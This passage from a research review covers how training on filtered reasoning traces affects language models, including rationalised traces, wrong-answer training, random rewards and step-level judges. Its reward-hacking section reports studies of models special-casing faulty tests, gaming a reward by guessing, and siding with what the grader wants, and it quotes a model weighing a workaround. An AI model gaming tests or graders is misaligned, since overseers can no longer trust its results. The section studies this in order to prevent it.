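Gemini wrote the rubrics, marked the solutions that trained the reward model and judged the final results, so the rubric-trained model could have learned to write in a way that Gemini tends to accept. Mang and colleagues checked for this by comparing Gemini's verdicts with human labels, and the two agreed on 88% of traces from each model. The most serious mistake for Pass@1024 is to accept a flawed trace. Gemini accepted 8 of the 152 flawed traces from the outcome-trained model and 1 of the 153 from the rubric-trained model, so these mistakes seem to have favoured the outcome-trained model, if anything. The check makes it unlikely that favouritism explains the gain in Verified Pass@1024. It doesn't show whether the rubrics themselves helped or whether any reward based on Gemini's judgement would have worked as well.

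### Showing the model the answer

If every attempt at a problem fails, the answer filter keeps none of them. In STaR, Zelikman and colleagues therefore showed the model the correct answer to each failed problem and asked for reasoning that led to it. If the new trace ended in that answer, they trained the model on the trace with the hint removed. They called this step rationalisation, and many later methods use some version of it.

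In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how such traces affect a model trained on them. Qwen3-8B wrote two sets of traces for the same 935 maths problems. The prompt for one set contained only the problem, while the prompt for the other also contained the answer and asked for reasoning that arrived at it. The researchers applied the same answer filter to both sets and trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on each.

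The copy trained on the first set scored 95.1% on MATH-500, almost the same as the original model. The copy trained on the second set scored 78.9%, a loss of 16.2 points. The loss was 27.2 points on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, and 4.9 points on GSM8K. Within MATH-500, the second copy lost nothing on the easiest problems and about 20 points on the hardest. These figures are averages over three training runs, which agreed closely on MATH-500.

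Length doesn't explain the difference. The traces written with the answer in view were usually shorter, so Lee and colleagues cut each of the other traces to the length of its counterpart and trained again, which gave an accuracy of 95.0%.

The wording of the request mattered much more than the presence of the answer:

| Prompt | MATH-500 accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Answer not shown | 95.1% |
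| Answer shown, with a request for reasoning that arrives at it | 78.9% |
| Answer shown, with an instruction to derive it from scratch and reveal it only at the end | 90.7% |
| Answer shown, with either of two neutral instructions | 93.7% and 94.3% |

Under the harmful prompt, the answer appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning in 47% of traces, compared with 27% when the model hadn't seen the answer. Lee and colleagues trained separate copies on the 438 traces where it appeared early and the 497 where it appeared later or not at all. In the first run, these copies scored 64.2% and 86.2%. Because the two groups contain different problems, the researchers also trained copies on the answer-blind traces for the same problems, and these scored 94.0% and 94.8%. Compared with the answer-blind traces, the early traces lowered the score by 29.8 points and the others by 8.6. Over three runs,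 the difference between the two losses averaged 16.9 points.

They also took each trace that stated the answer early and deleted only the line where the answer first appeared. This removed about 1.4% of the text, and accuracy rose from 64.2% to 88.8%. However, about half of the answer-blind traces for these problems also stated the answer early, and training on them did no harm. An early answer may be harmful when nothing in the trace accounts for it, but not when the model has worked it out quickly.

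A model trained on the harmful traces has learned to write as if it already had the answer, which it lacks on a new problem. It stated answers earlier than the other copy, wrote longer traces and failed to finish 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4%. Across eight models that each trained on their own traces, the loss ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points, and it was larger for models whose early answers increased more when they could see the solution. In programming, where the model saw a reference solution, the loss was 9.5 points.

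Lee and colleagues found no harm on multiple-choice tests. The copy trained on the harmful traces scored 40.2% on GPQA-Diamond, against 37.6% for the other copy, and 54.0% against 54.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They conclude that the traces do harm only when a task requires a derivation. This would explain why rationalisation helped in STaR, since CommonsenseQA is multiple choice. However, Qwen3-8B without this training scored only 41.9% on GPQA-Diamond. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 58.1% for the same model, so Lee and colleagues' version of the test may not have drawn out much reasoning.

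In practice, rationalised traces usually make up only part of the training data. When Lee and colleagues imitated STaR by adding them only for the problems the model had failed, they made up 46% of the data and accuracy fell by 4.0 points, from 95.2% to 91.2%. A weaker model, which had more to gain from training, lost 1.5 points. The models presumably learned something from the added problems that offset part of the damage.

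Peng and colleagues used 100,000 questions from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. A large model saw a finished response to each question and wrote reasoning to go with it. Training Qwen3-8B on the results cut its accuracy on AIME 2025 from 70.0% to 33.3% and on GPQA-Diamond from 58.1% to 49.5%. Some of this loss would probably have happened even if the large model had not seen the responses, because the training questions contained little competition-level maths.

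Telling the large model not to reveal the answer until the end hardly helped, with AIME accuracy at 35.0%. Peng and colleagues measured how much seeing the answer reduced the model's uncertainty about each next word, and found that this instruction increased its dependence on the answer. They attribute this to the model having to keep track of the answer to avoid mentioning it. AIME accuracy rose to 40.0% when the large model first wrote an outline of the kinds of step needed, such as planning, inference and checking, without any results. Training the model to write such outlines raised accuracy to 44.2%.

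A reward for hiding the answer can do even more harm. One of the rewards in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) was −1 if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the trace and +1 if it didn't. It was meant to stop the model from copying the answer into its reasoning, but the model trained on it with GRPO learned to avoid the correct number while reasoning and then guess.

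### Rationalised and lucky traces

Traces written to fit a known answer are rationalised, but they aren't necessarily lucky. If a prompt asks the model to simplify 16/64 and also contains the answer, 1/4, the model doesn't need luck to reach it, and every step it writes may be valid. Lee and colleagues didn't check the steps, so their experiment can't show whether invalid steps caused any of the 16-point drop, let alone that lucky traces caused all of it.

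The comparison shows that passing the answer filter is weak evidence of a trace's value for training. The two sets had the same problems and the same correct answers, but training on one left the model's performance unchanged, while training on the other made it much worse. In the filtering formula, putting the answer in the prompt brings both $a$ and $b$ close to 1, because both sound and flawed traces can end with that answer. Filtering then hardly changes the share of traces that are sound.

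A model might also rationalise an answer it memorised in pre-training, without anyone showing it the answer. Mang and colleagues suspected that this explained some miracle steps. An answer filter would keep those traces too, but Lee and colleagues' results may not apply to them, because a model that reproduces a memorised answer during training may do so again later.

### Stricter filters and different weights

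The most direct test of a stricter filter is in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking on GSM8K over five rounds of rejection sampling. One version filtered traces only by their final answer. The other also rejected traces in which a program found too many wrong calculations, a quantity that changed without explanation, or an impossible value such as a negative number of people. These checks removed about 34% of the traces with correct answers.

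| Filter | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Answer and steps | 80.5% | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% |

The answer filter was slightly ahead after one round and 5.2 points behind after five. On MATH-500, which neither version trained on, its final score was 46.2%, compared with 51.2% for the other version. This pattern is consistent with flawed traces doing little harm at first but more as each round of training builds on the last.

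But many of the rejected traces were probably sound. In human audits of other models, between 3% and 20% of correct GSM8K answers came with flawed reasoning, well below the 34% rejected here. A word-matching program can easily mistake two different totals for one total that changed. Zhang also didn't compare the step checks with dropping the same number of correct-answer traces at random.

The token limit is another concern. Zhang's tests allowed 2,048 tokens per problem, and the model started at 45.5% on MATH-500. Lee and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens and measured 96.0% for the closely related Qwen3-4B. Many of the model's traces in Zhang's tests must have hit the limit, so the stricter filter may have helped partly by favouring shorter traces.

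Removing traces can improve a model for reasons unrelated to luck. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) removed the 10% of DeepSeek-R1's traces that branched most often into new lines of attack. Average accuracy after training rose by 1.5 points for one model and 3.0 for another. Removing the longest traces didn't have a similar effect. Exploring several approaches isn't a flaw, so a gain from filtering doesn't by itself show that the discarded traces were unsound.

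Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, kept every trace and changed the weights. To avoid GRPO's extra weight on rare correct answers, which may be guesses, their method, SignBalance, gives every correct trace the same advantage $c$ and every wrong one

$$-c \, \frac{n^+}{n^-}$$

where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers in the group. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on maths problems. On four tests with few possible answers, where guessing works best, average accuracy was 43.1%, compared with 38.5% for GRPO. On four tests with open answers there was practically no difference, at 30.1% and 30.0%.

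This fits the idea that GRPO over-rewards guesses, but the evidence is weak. DAPO, which wasn't designed to address guessing, reached 42.8% on the tests with few possible answers. SignBalance also doesn't distinguish guesses from sound traces. With $c = 1$, its advantages equal GRPO's multiplied by $\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$, so the balance between correct and wrong traces within each group stays the same. The method gives less weight than GRPO does to problems the model rarely solves and more to those it usually solves. That reduces the influence of lucky guesses, but also of rare sound solutions.

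Even a perfect filter might not prevent flawed positives. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a model trained on clean traces of school-level maths problems still produced flawed positives, and more often as the problems got longer. The share of its correct answers that came with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% on problems with 15 operations to 31.6% on problems with 23.

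## What models learn from a trace besides its answer

A model trained on a flawed trace may learn its valid steps, its way of laying out the work and habits such as checking a result, rather than the flaw that people worry about in lucky traces. In some experiments, models improved after training on traces with wrong answers. In others, models picked up an unwanted habit even though every training example had passed a strict check on its answer.

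### Training on wrong answers

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, trained small models on three kinds of solution:

- solutions written by people, all of them correct
- traces from a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, that reached the right answer
- traces from the same larger model that reached a wrong answer, which an answer filter would discard

They sampled 64 traces per problem from the larger model and, where possible, picked one right and one wrong at random. The table gives each small model's accuracy after training. MBPP is a set of short Python exercises. Countdown, which has no human solutions, asks for an equation that combines three or four given numbers to reach a target.

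| Model trained | Test | Human solutions | Wrong-answer traces | Right-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | MATH-500 | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B | MATH-500 | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| Gemma-2-2B | GSM8K | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MBPP | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Countdown | – | 16% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | – | 21% | 38% |

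Wrong-answer traces beat correct human solutions in every row that has both. The human solutions were a weak baseline, though, because training on them did not improve on what the models scored untrained with four worked examples in the prompt, which was 17% for Gemma-2-2B on MATH-500 and 39% for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. Wrong-answer traces also had no advantage for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was already good at maths. It started at 53% on MATH-500 and scored 56% after training on human solutions, 53% on wrong-answer traces and 52% on right-answer traces. All the scores after training are the best at any point in training, which makes small gaps less reliable.

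The difference between the last two columns shows how much the answer filter contributes. The filter added 2 to 4 points on MATH-500, 6 on MBPP for Llama and 17 to 20 on Countdown. It added nothing on GSM8K, but the two sets of traces in that comparison weren't matched by problem. The larger model gave a wrong answer to only 594 of the GSM8K problems, which were presumably harder than average, and Chandra and colleagues compared these traces with right-answer traces for 594 problems chosen at random. Training on the wrong-answer traces may have worked well because their problems were more instructive.

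The models may have improved most on Countdown because its answers are hard to get right by luck. The answer is an equation such as (86 − 50) + 63 − 42 = 57, and anyone can confirm that it uses each number once and reaches the target. A passing equation is a complete solution whatever the model wrote before it, so $b$ in the filtering formula is close to zero and the filter separates good work from bad very well. A GSM8K answer is only a number, so a correct one is weaker evidence of good work. However, the models were also worst at Countdown before training, which could explain the gap just as well.

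### Valid steps and familiar wording

Chandra and colleagues suggest two reasons why traces with wrong answers help. The simpler one is that many of these traces are mostly right. In their example, a student must choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, including English and at least one maths course. Three programmes include both maths courses, three include only Algebra and three include only Geometry, so the answer is 9.

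One trace from the larger model counted the three programmes with both maths courses, then counted the same three twice more under other descriptions, and got 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, which is the correct answer. Another trace split the problem into the correct three cases but took the number of ways to choose two courses from three to be 6 instead of 3, and got 3 + 6 + 6 = 15. An answer filter keeps the first trace even though its approach to the problem is wrong, and discards the second, which needs only one number corrected.

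To see how common this was, the researchers read ten traces with right answers and ten with wrong ones from each of two models, Gemma and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Among the right-answer traces, 4 of Gemma's and 2 of Qwen's had fundamentally wrong reasoning. Among the wrong-answer traces, 6 of Gemma's and 7 of Qwen's had only minor problems. The samples are tiny, but they show that both sets mixed good and bad reasoning, so the experiment did not compare sound reasoning with unsound.

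The other explanation is that a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it would write itself. One measure of this resemblance is the loss at the start of training, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. For Gemma-2-2B, it was 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.57 on the larger model's right-answer traces. This means the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 42% in the human solutions and 57% in the traces. Wrong-answer traces were about as predictable as right-answer ones, with a loss of 0.58.

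To test this, Chandra and colleagues had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without changing the mathematics. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B, higher than with any other training set. The wording clearly matters, but it is less clear that closeness explains the gain, because paraphrasing hardly made the text more predictable. Perplexity, which measures how many options the model is effectively choosing between at each token, fell only from 4.00 to 3.87. In the published example, the paraphrase also ends with a standard sentence announcing the final answer, which the human solution lacks, so some of the gain may come from learning to present answers in a consistent form.

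### When nearly everything is wrong

Another of the team's experiments shows that closeness can't be the whole explanation. They asked the larger model for completely flawed solutions, with made-up formulas and false lemmas. One problem says that 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade and asks how many lemons make 4 gallons. The correct answer is 3, but the flawed solution multiplies by the square root of 24 along the way, divides by the cube root of 4 and arrives at 9.26. Chandra and colleagues mixed such traces with right-answer ones in different proportions and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture.

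| Share of deliberately flawed traces | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Loss at the start of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.57 |
| 25% | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% | 8% | 0.59 |

Accuracy fell by nearly two thirds with the flawed traces, even though they were almost exactly as close to the model's own writing as the good ones, so the content of the steps makes a large difference when closeness is equal.

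Replacing a quarter of the right-answer traces with flawed ones removed five of the six points that the right-answer traces had gained over human solutions. The researchers describe this result as tolerance of moderate error, since 18% is still a point above the score with human solutions. The score in the bottom row is also lower than the 12% that the model scored before any training, when it saw no worked examples, so the flawed traces taught the model something harmful as well as taking the place of useful ones.

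That harmful lesson may have been to give wrong answers, because the researchers made sure every deliberately flawed trace ended in one. None of their training sets isolated lucky traces, which combine bad reasoning with a right answer. The results show that a trace can be useful even when its answer is wrong, but they don't show that lucky traces are harmless.

### Structure, content and the value of filtering

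Other researchers have found that models can learn from traces with serious defects. Gandhi and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama model example traces that checked their own work and backtracked from dead ends, then trained it with reinforcement learning on Countdown. The examples prepared the model about as well when their answers were wrong as when they were right. Li and colleagues (2025) concluded that the structure of long traces matters more than their content, because wrong answers and altered numbers did little damage compared with shuffling the steps.

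Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to find paths through mazes, using the record of a search algorithm as the trace. When they swapped each record for one from an unrelated maze, the networks still found paths about as well, so the trace can't have been guiding the solution in the way its text suggests. Yu and colleagues similarly found tasks on which the trace had little causal effect on the answer. Flaws in the trace would probably do little harm to accuracy on those tasks.

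The OpenThoughts project (2025), which builds open training data for reasoning models, tried several ways to filter a teacher model's traces by their answers and found no clear benefit over keeping them all. One likely reason is that a strong teacher is usually right. If 90% of its answers are correct, the filter removes only one trace in ten, mostly from hard problems, whose traces may be the most valuable. Filtering should matter more when a model trains on its own traces and fails often, as in STaR, where a weak model trained on everything it wrote would have imitated mostly failures.

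All of these findings concern accuracy. A model can become more accurate while its written reasoning gets worse, as Jiang and colleagues' student models did in medicine. A filter that doesn't affect accuracy could therefore still affect how sound the reasoning is.

### Random rewards

The reward, like the content of training traces, may matter less than people assumed. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning using random rewards. Some Qwen models scored higher on maths tests afterwards, even though the rewards didn't depend on the answer or the reasoning.

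A random reward contains no information about which traces are good. Under GRPO, every trace in a group then has an expected advantage of zero, so a sound trace and a lucky one are equally likely to be reinforced. Any systematic improvement must come from another source, such as the limits on each update, which can favour what the model already does most often. If that behaviour works well, repeating it more consistently raises the score.

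In a reply, Wu and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation: the models had already seen the test problems. If Qwen's pre-training data contained the questions and answers of popular maths benchmarks, almost any training could make it recall them more readily. Random rewards did not help on newly generated problems, which could not have been in the data. Mang and colleagues' evidence that a Qwen model could often produce right answers without reasoning also supports this explanation.

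Outside maths, Rad and colleagues' Qwen model barely improved at Python problems when the checker's verdicts were worthless. The results with random rewards seem to be mainly a reason for caution about benchmarks and Qwen models, and are weak evidence that the reward doesn't matter. That caution applies to many experiments on selecting traces, including several described earlier, because they used Qwen models and public maths tests.

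### A habit that passes a perfect check

So far the flaws have mostly been less contagious than one might fear. The opposite result comes from Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, who studied reward hacking, meaning that a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming exercises with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A test might require, for instance, that the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 be 20. The only way to pass every test was to write a special case for the faulty one, which counted as a hack. The experiment then went as follows:

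1. Add an instruction telling the model to pass the tests even if it has to special-case them. With this instruction, it hacked 28% of the time.
2. Sample ten solutions per problem and keep only ones that don't hack, according to a model judge. The researchers also inspected the data by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed, which left 146 examples.
3. Delete the instruction from the prompts, and train the model on the honest solutions as if it had written them in response to an ordinary request.
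4. Test the model on new problems of the same kind.

After training, the model hacked significantly more often, even though the training had never rewarded a hack. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts, training on the same solutions made the model hack less.

The explanation seems to be in the traces. The model mentioned the test cases in half of them, wrote that it intended to pass the tests in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In the exercise about the smallest number, it wrote that it could add a conditional to get around the faulty expected value, but decided to implement the correct logic first. The final code did not special-case the test, so the example passed the filter. But training on the example reinforced the idea of working around the test along with the code.

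Training on traces in which the model decides not to hack can still increase hacking if it makes the model consider hacking more often. Suppose, for example, that a model considers hacking in 5% of its attempts and goes through with it in 60% of those, so that it hacks 3% of the time. If training raises the first figure to 30% and lowers the second to 20%, the model hacks 6% of the time. If the model had instead considered hacking in 90% of its attempts both before and after training, the same drop from 60% to 20% would have reduced its hacking rate from 54% to 18%.

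Azarbal and colleagues found this kind of difference between models. The same 146 examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before training. In every model, removing the instruction from the training prompts led to more hacking than leaving it in.

The transfer to other models also helps to rule out subliminal learning as an explanation. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard demonstration, in which a model told to be obsessed with cats writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained only on those numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats too. Azarbal and colleagues would have expected a hidden signal like this in the honest solutions to affect only the model that produced them. Such a signal may still have contributed, because the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the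 solutions. Researchers dispute how general subliminal learning is, and the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's main parameters unchanged.

The result calls for caution because the experiment covers only one programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers also report that training on honest solutions without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. A reader objected that this comparison is misleading because the ordinary training kept the instruction in its prompts and so taught the model to hack when told to. The labels identified hacking perfectly but did not guarantee correct code. One published example is supposed to count the swaps needed to sort a list of zeros and ones, but its code returns 0 for the list 1, 0, which needs one swap.

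These traces did not reach their answers by luck, which is part of why the result matters for lucky traces. Considering a hack and rejecting it doesn't change the answer, so by the usual definition it is at worst a harmless error. A marker who checked only whether valid steps supported the answer would have passed most of the 146 examples. Training on harmless errors may therefore be less safe than it seems if they all tend toward the same behavior.

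The change of prompt was essential, however. The model had written its traces under an instruction that was removed for training, so they contained more talk of passing tests than it would have produced without that instruction. When the prompt stayed the same, as it does in ordinary GRPO and the basic loop of STaR, training on the honest examples reduced hacking. The risk is greater in distillation, and in methods that show a model the answer and then delete the hint, because those traces also come from circumstances that the trained model won't share. Reinforcement learning on unchanged prompts still carries some risk. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that screening out every successful exploit did not always stop exploits from emerging.

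### Which traits spread

Several researchers have recently tried to predict which habits training will make more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. The equation has one term for selection and another for changes that occur as the trait is passed on. Applied to an answer filter, the selection term is

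$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\text{Cov}(r, z)}{\bar{r}}$$

Here $z$ is a trace's level of the trait, $r$ is its reward and the bars stand for averages. The covariance is positive if traces with more of the trait tend to earn more reward. When the trait is soundness, this is the filtering formula in another form.

This form is useful because $z$ can be any trait, such as length, politeness or a tendency to guess, and it doesn't have to cause the reward. Suppose that half of a model's traces restate the problem first, and that these reach the right answer 60% of the time while the others do so 40% of the time. Filtering raises the share that restate the problem from 50% to 60%, even if restating doesn't help and is only more common when the model has understood the question. Biologists call the same effect hitchhiking when a gene spreads because it sits near a useful one.

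GRPO is less likely than an answer filter to reward some traits that merely coincide with correct answers. A filter that keeps every correct trace favours traits that are common on easy problems, because those problems supply more of the surviving traces. GRPO compares each trace only with others for the same problem, so a trait gains no advantage from being common on easy problems.

*Trait Hitchhiking* tested the equation on internal features of a model during GRPO training on GSM8K. It tracked one feature that initially correlated positively with reward, one that correlated negatively and one that was neutral. Each feature's initial correlation was associated with the direction of its change, though the size and course of the change varied. The correlation can shift as the model learns, so a forecast made at the start may not hold for long.

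Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, meant to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what will be rewarded. *Physics of RL*, a toy mathematical model, leads to the same hypothesis.

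A made-up example shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose there are 1,000 training updates, and each one that rewards a habit makes it 1% more common relative to traces without it. A narrow trick that works on one kind of problem starts out in one trace for every ten ordinary ones, and a general habit of pleasing the grader in one for every 10,000. If all the updates use that kind of problem, both grow about 21,000-fold, and the trick remains 1,000 times as common as the habit. If the updates are spread evenly over ten kinds of problem, the trick is rewarded in only 100 of them and grows 2.7-fold, while the general habit still grows 21,000-fold and ends up in more than half of the traces.

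Variety is therefore good protection against digit-cancelling, which fails on almost every fraction, but it may encourage habits that earn reward everywhere without being good reasoning, such as writing an answer in whatever form the grader tends to accept. The evidence on real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that later versions of a model from a single training run sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

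### Scattered errors and consistent habits

The two sets of results are compatible if models learn some kinds of flaws more readily than others. They probably tend to learn consistent habits more than scattered errors. Suppose 60% of the traces in a training set get 7 × 8 wrong. If the wrong values vary and none appears in more than 10% of the traces, 56 is still the most common continuation, and a model that always writes its most likely next token will give the right answer. If all the wrong traces have 54 instead, the model will learn to write 54.

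Chandra and colleagues cite earlier work that fits this reading. Havrilla and Iyer (2024) found that models tolerate large amounts of local noise in training traces, such as single miscalculations, but are very sensitive to even small amounts of logical error that corrupts later steps. Training on the wrong-answer traces in *Shape of Thought* helped, and those traces often had only minor problems. Training on the deliberately flawed traces, which had invented formulas in common, did harm. In the reward-hacking experiment, the common feature was a heavy focus on the tests.

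If this is right, the good results with wrong-answer traces are only weak evidence that lucky traces are harmless. A random mistake usually changes the answer, so an answer filter removes most of the errors that would have averaged out in training anyway. The flaws that get through are more often ones that repeatedly lead to the right answer, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 or stopping after a few examples instead of giving a proof. Filtering leaves fewer flawed traces, but a model may be more likely to learn the flaws in those that remain.

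This is an inference from experiments that used different models, tasks and methods, and none of them tested it. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same problems, with the same number of lucky traces in each training set. In one set, all the lucky traces would use the same invalid method, and in the other, each would go wrong in its own way. The two sets of traces would need to match in length and in how well the model predicted them before training, so that differences in these couldn't explain the result. If consistency matters, the copy trained on a single invalid method should do worse than the other on new problems where that method fails, and its traces should use that method.

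Readers of the reward-hacking study proposed a simpler experiment on habits that pass a perfect check, in which the model trains on the honest code without the reasoning. One predicted that most of the extra hacking would vanish. Azarbal agreed that the test would be valuable. If the hacking persisted, the written thoughts about passing tests could not be its only source, and a developer could not remove the habit just by editing the traces.

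## Whether checking the steps works better

The obvious remedy for lucky reasoning is process supervision, which judges a trace by its steps as well as its answer. A perfect judge would reject a step that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes, even though the answer is right. In practice, the judge is usually a language model trained on labels that may themselves depend on luck, and a model trained against it can learn to score well without reasoning well.

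### The early comparisons

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues trained one copy of a model to imitate solutions written by people and another on its own traces that reached the correct final answer. The two copies gave wrong answers at similar rates, 22.3% and 23.5%. But 11.4% of the first copy's correct answers had a flawed trace, compared with 19.8% of the second's.

The researchers also trained judges to score traces and pick the best of 96 attempts at each problem. A judge trained on people's labels for each step reduced the imitating model's flawed share to 3.5%. A judge trained only on whether each trace's final answer was correct did nearly as well, at 4.4%. Its scores agreed more closely with people's step labels than with the answer labels it was trained on.

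*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how this can happen. If valid steps almost always lead to a correct answer and invalid ones to a wrong answer, a judge can't predict the answer well without tracking whether the steps are valid. In the filtering formula, this means $a$ is close to 1 and $b$ is close to 0. This condition roughly holds for school-level word problems, but much less so for olympiad problems. Uesato and colleagues warned that their finding might be specific to GSM8K.

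They also chose the training traces with the answer-trained judge instead of the answer filter. In a model given only five human solutions, this cut the flawed share from 12.4% to 5.5%. The human readers disagreed a lot, especially about the 12.4%, which would be 2.1% if both readers had to find a mistake and 22.8% if only one did.

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected 800,000 human labels for solution steps on harder problems, from the MATH set. Their judge estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but if one drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.08. On 234 recent exam questions in maths and science, the solutions this judge picked had the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a judge trained on answers and 61.3% for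 taking the most common answer.

Those two judges had been trained on different solutions, so the team ran a fairer comparison with small models, using the large step judge in place of human labellers. Step labels again produced the best judge. The judge trained on the large judge's verdict on each whole solution came second, and the one trained on a check of the final answer came last. The large judge could reject many lucky solutions that the answer check accepted, which explains the gap between the two weaker judges. Lightman and colleagues warn that this weakness of answer checking is "arguably over-emphasized" in MATH, and they prefer the whole-solution verdicts as a baseline. Step labels also beat that baseline, so their advantage doesn't come only from catching lucky solutions, as they also mark where a solution went wrong.

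These results concern selection among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately didn't train the model that wrote the solutions, and they counted a selection as a success if its final answer was right. The experiment therefore shows that a step judge finds more correct answers, but not that rewarding steps makes a model reason better. To get more from each label, they mostly showed labellers convincing solutions with wrong answers, so the judge was probably trained on few solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

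### How developers score steps now

Outcome rewards are still the core of reasoning training. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), outcome rewards scale well wherever a checker exists but give little information about individual steps, while step rewards give more feedback but need expensive labels and are easier to exploit. Mixtures of the two are hard to balance.

Some developers train a judge to score each step, while others ask a general reasoning model to check the work. In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model checked each step separately, eight times, and took a majority vote. It scored 82.8 on ProcessBench, the collection of solutions in which people had marked the first error. The best specially trained judge, which had 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3.

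Step scores can also be used to choose which traces a model trains on. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested several ways to combine the scores and found that averaging them worked best. Using the lowest score did worse, probably because one mistaken low score can get a good trace rejected. But averaging is a poor way to detect lucky reasoning, which may contain only one invalid step. A trace with nine perfect steps and one invalid step still averages 0.9.

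### Step labels that depend on the answer

Because human labels are expensive, many researchers make step labels from final answers. The method, called Monte Carlo estimation, goes like this:

1. Take a solution written by a model and cut it off after a given step.
2. Have a model complete it several times, often eight.
3. Label the step correct if any of the completions reaches the right answer, and incorrect if none does. (Some researchers use the share of successful completions instead.)
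4. Do the same for the other steps.

*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) names Math-Shepherd, MiPS and OmegaPRM as systems that work this way. OmegaPRM saves computation by finding the first error with a binary search.

This lets luck back in. After the line that cancels the sixes in 16/64, every completion will say 1/4, so the invalid step counts as correct. One-off luck gets in too. If a model has a chance $g$ of reaching the right answer after an invalid step, the chance that at least one of eight completions does so is

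$$1 - (1-g)^8$$

With $g = 0.1$, the method labels the invalid step correct 57% of the time. It can also label a valid step incorrect, because it does so whenever all eight completions fail. If a model can finish a hard problem from a valid step only 5% of the time, that happens in 66% of cases. Requiring more successes would reject more invalid steps but also more valid ones.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that stricter thresholds produced worse judges. They also compared judges trained on labels from different sources. The error-finding score in the table combines how often a judge locates the first error in flawed solutions with how often it accepts sound ones. The last column shows how often the judge's pick from eight solutions had the right answer.

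| Source of step labels | Training examples | Error-finding score | Right answer picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Completions (the team's own data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Another language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were by far the best for finding errors, despite being fewer. They had no advantage for picking answers, where the differences were small and every judge did worse than taking the most common answer (66.2%). The picking test counts a lucky solution as a success, so a judge can score lower by correctly rejecting one.

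Zhang and colleagues think that tuning judges on tests like this has led many of them to judge the answer instead of the steps. Four publicly available step judges gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. In a ten-step solution, a step chosen at random would be the last one 10% of the time. For judges trained on completions, the last step's score alone was also a better guide to the right answer than all the step scores combined. That makes sense, because these judges learn to estimate the chance of reaching a correct answer from each point, and the estimate is most accurate at the end. For judges trained on labels from people or from another language model, combining the scores worked better.

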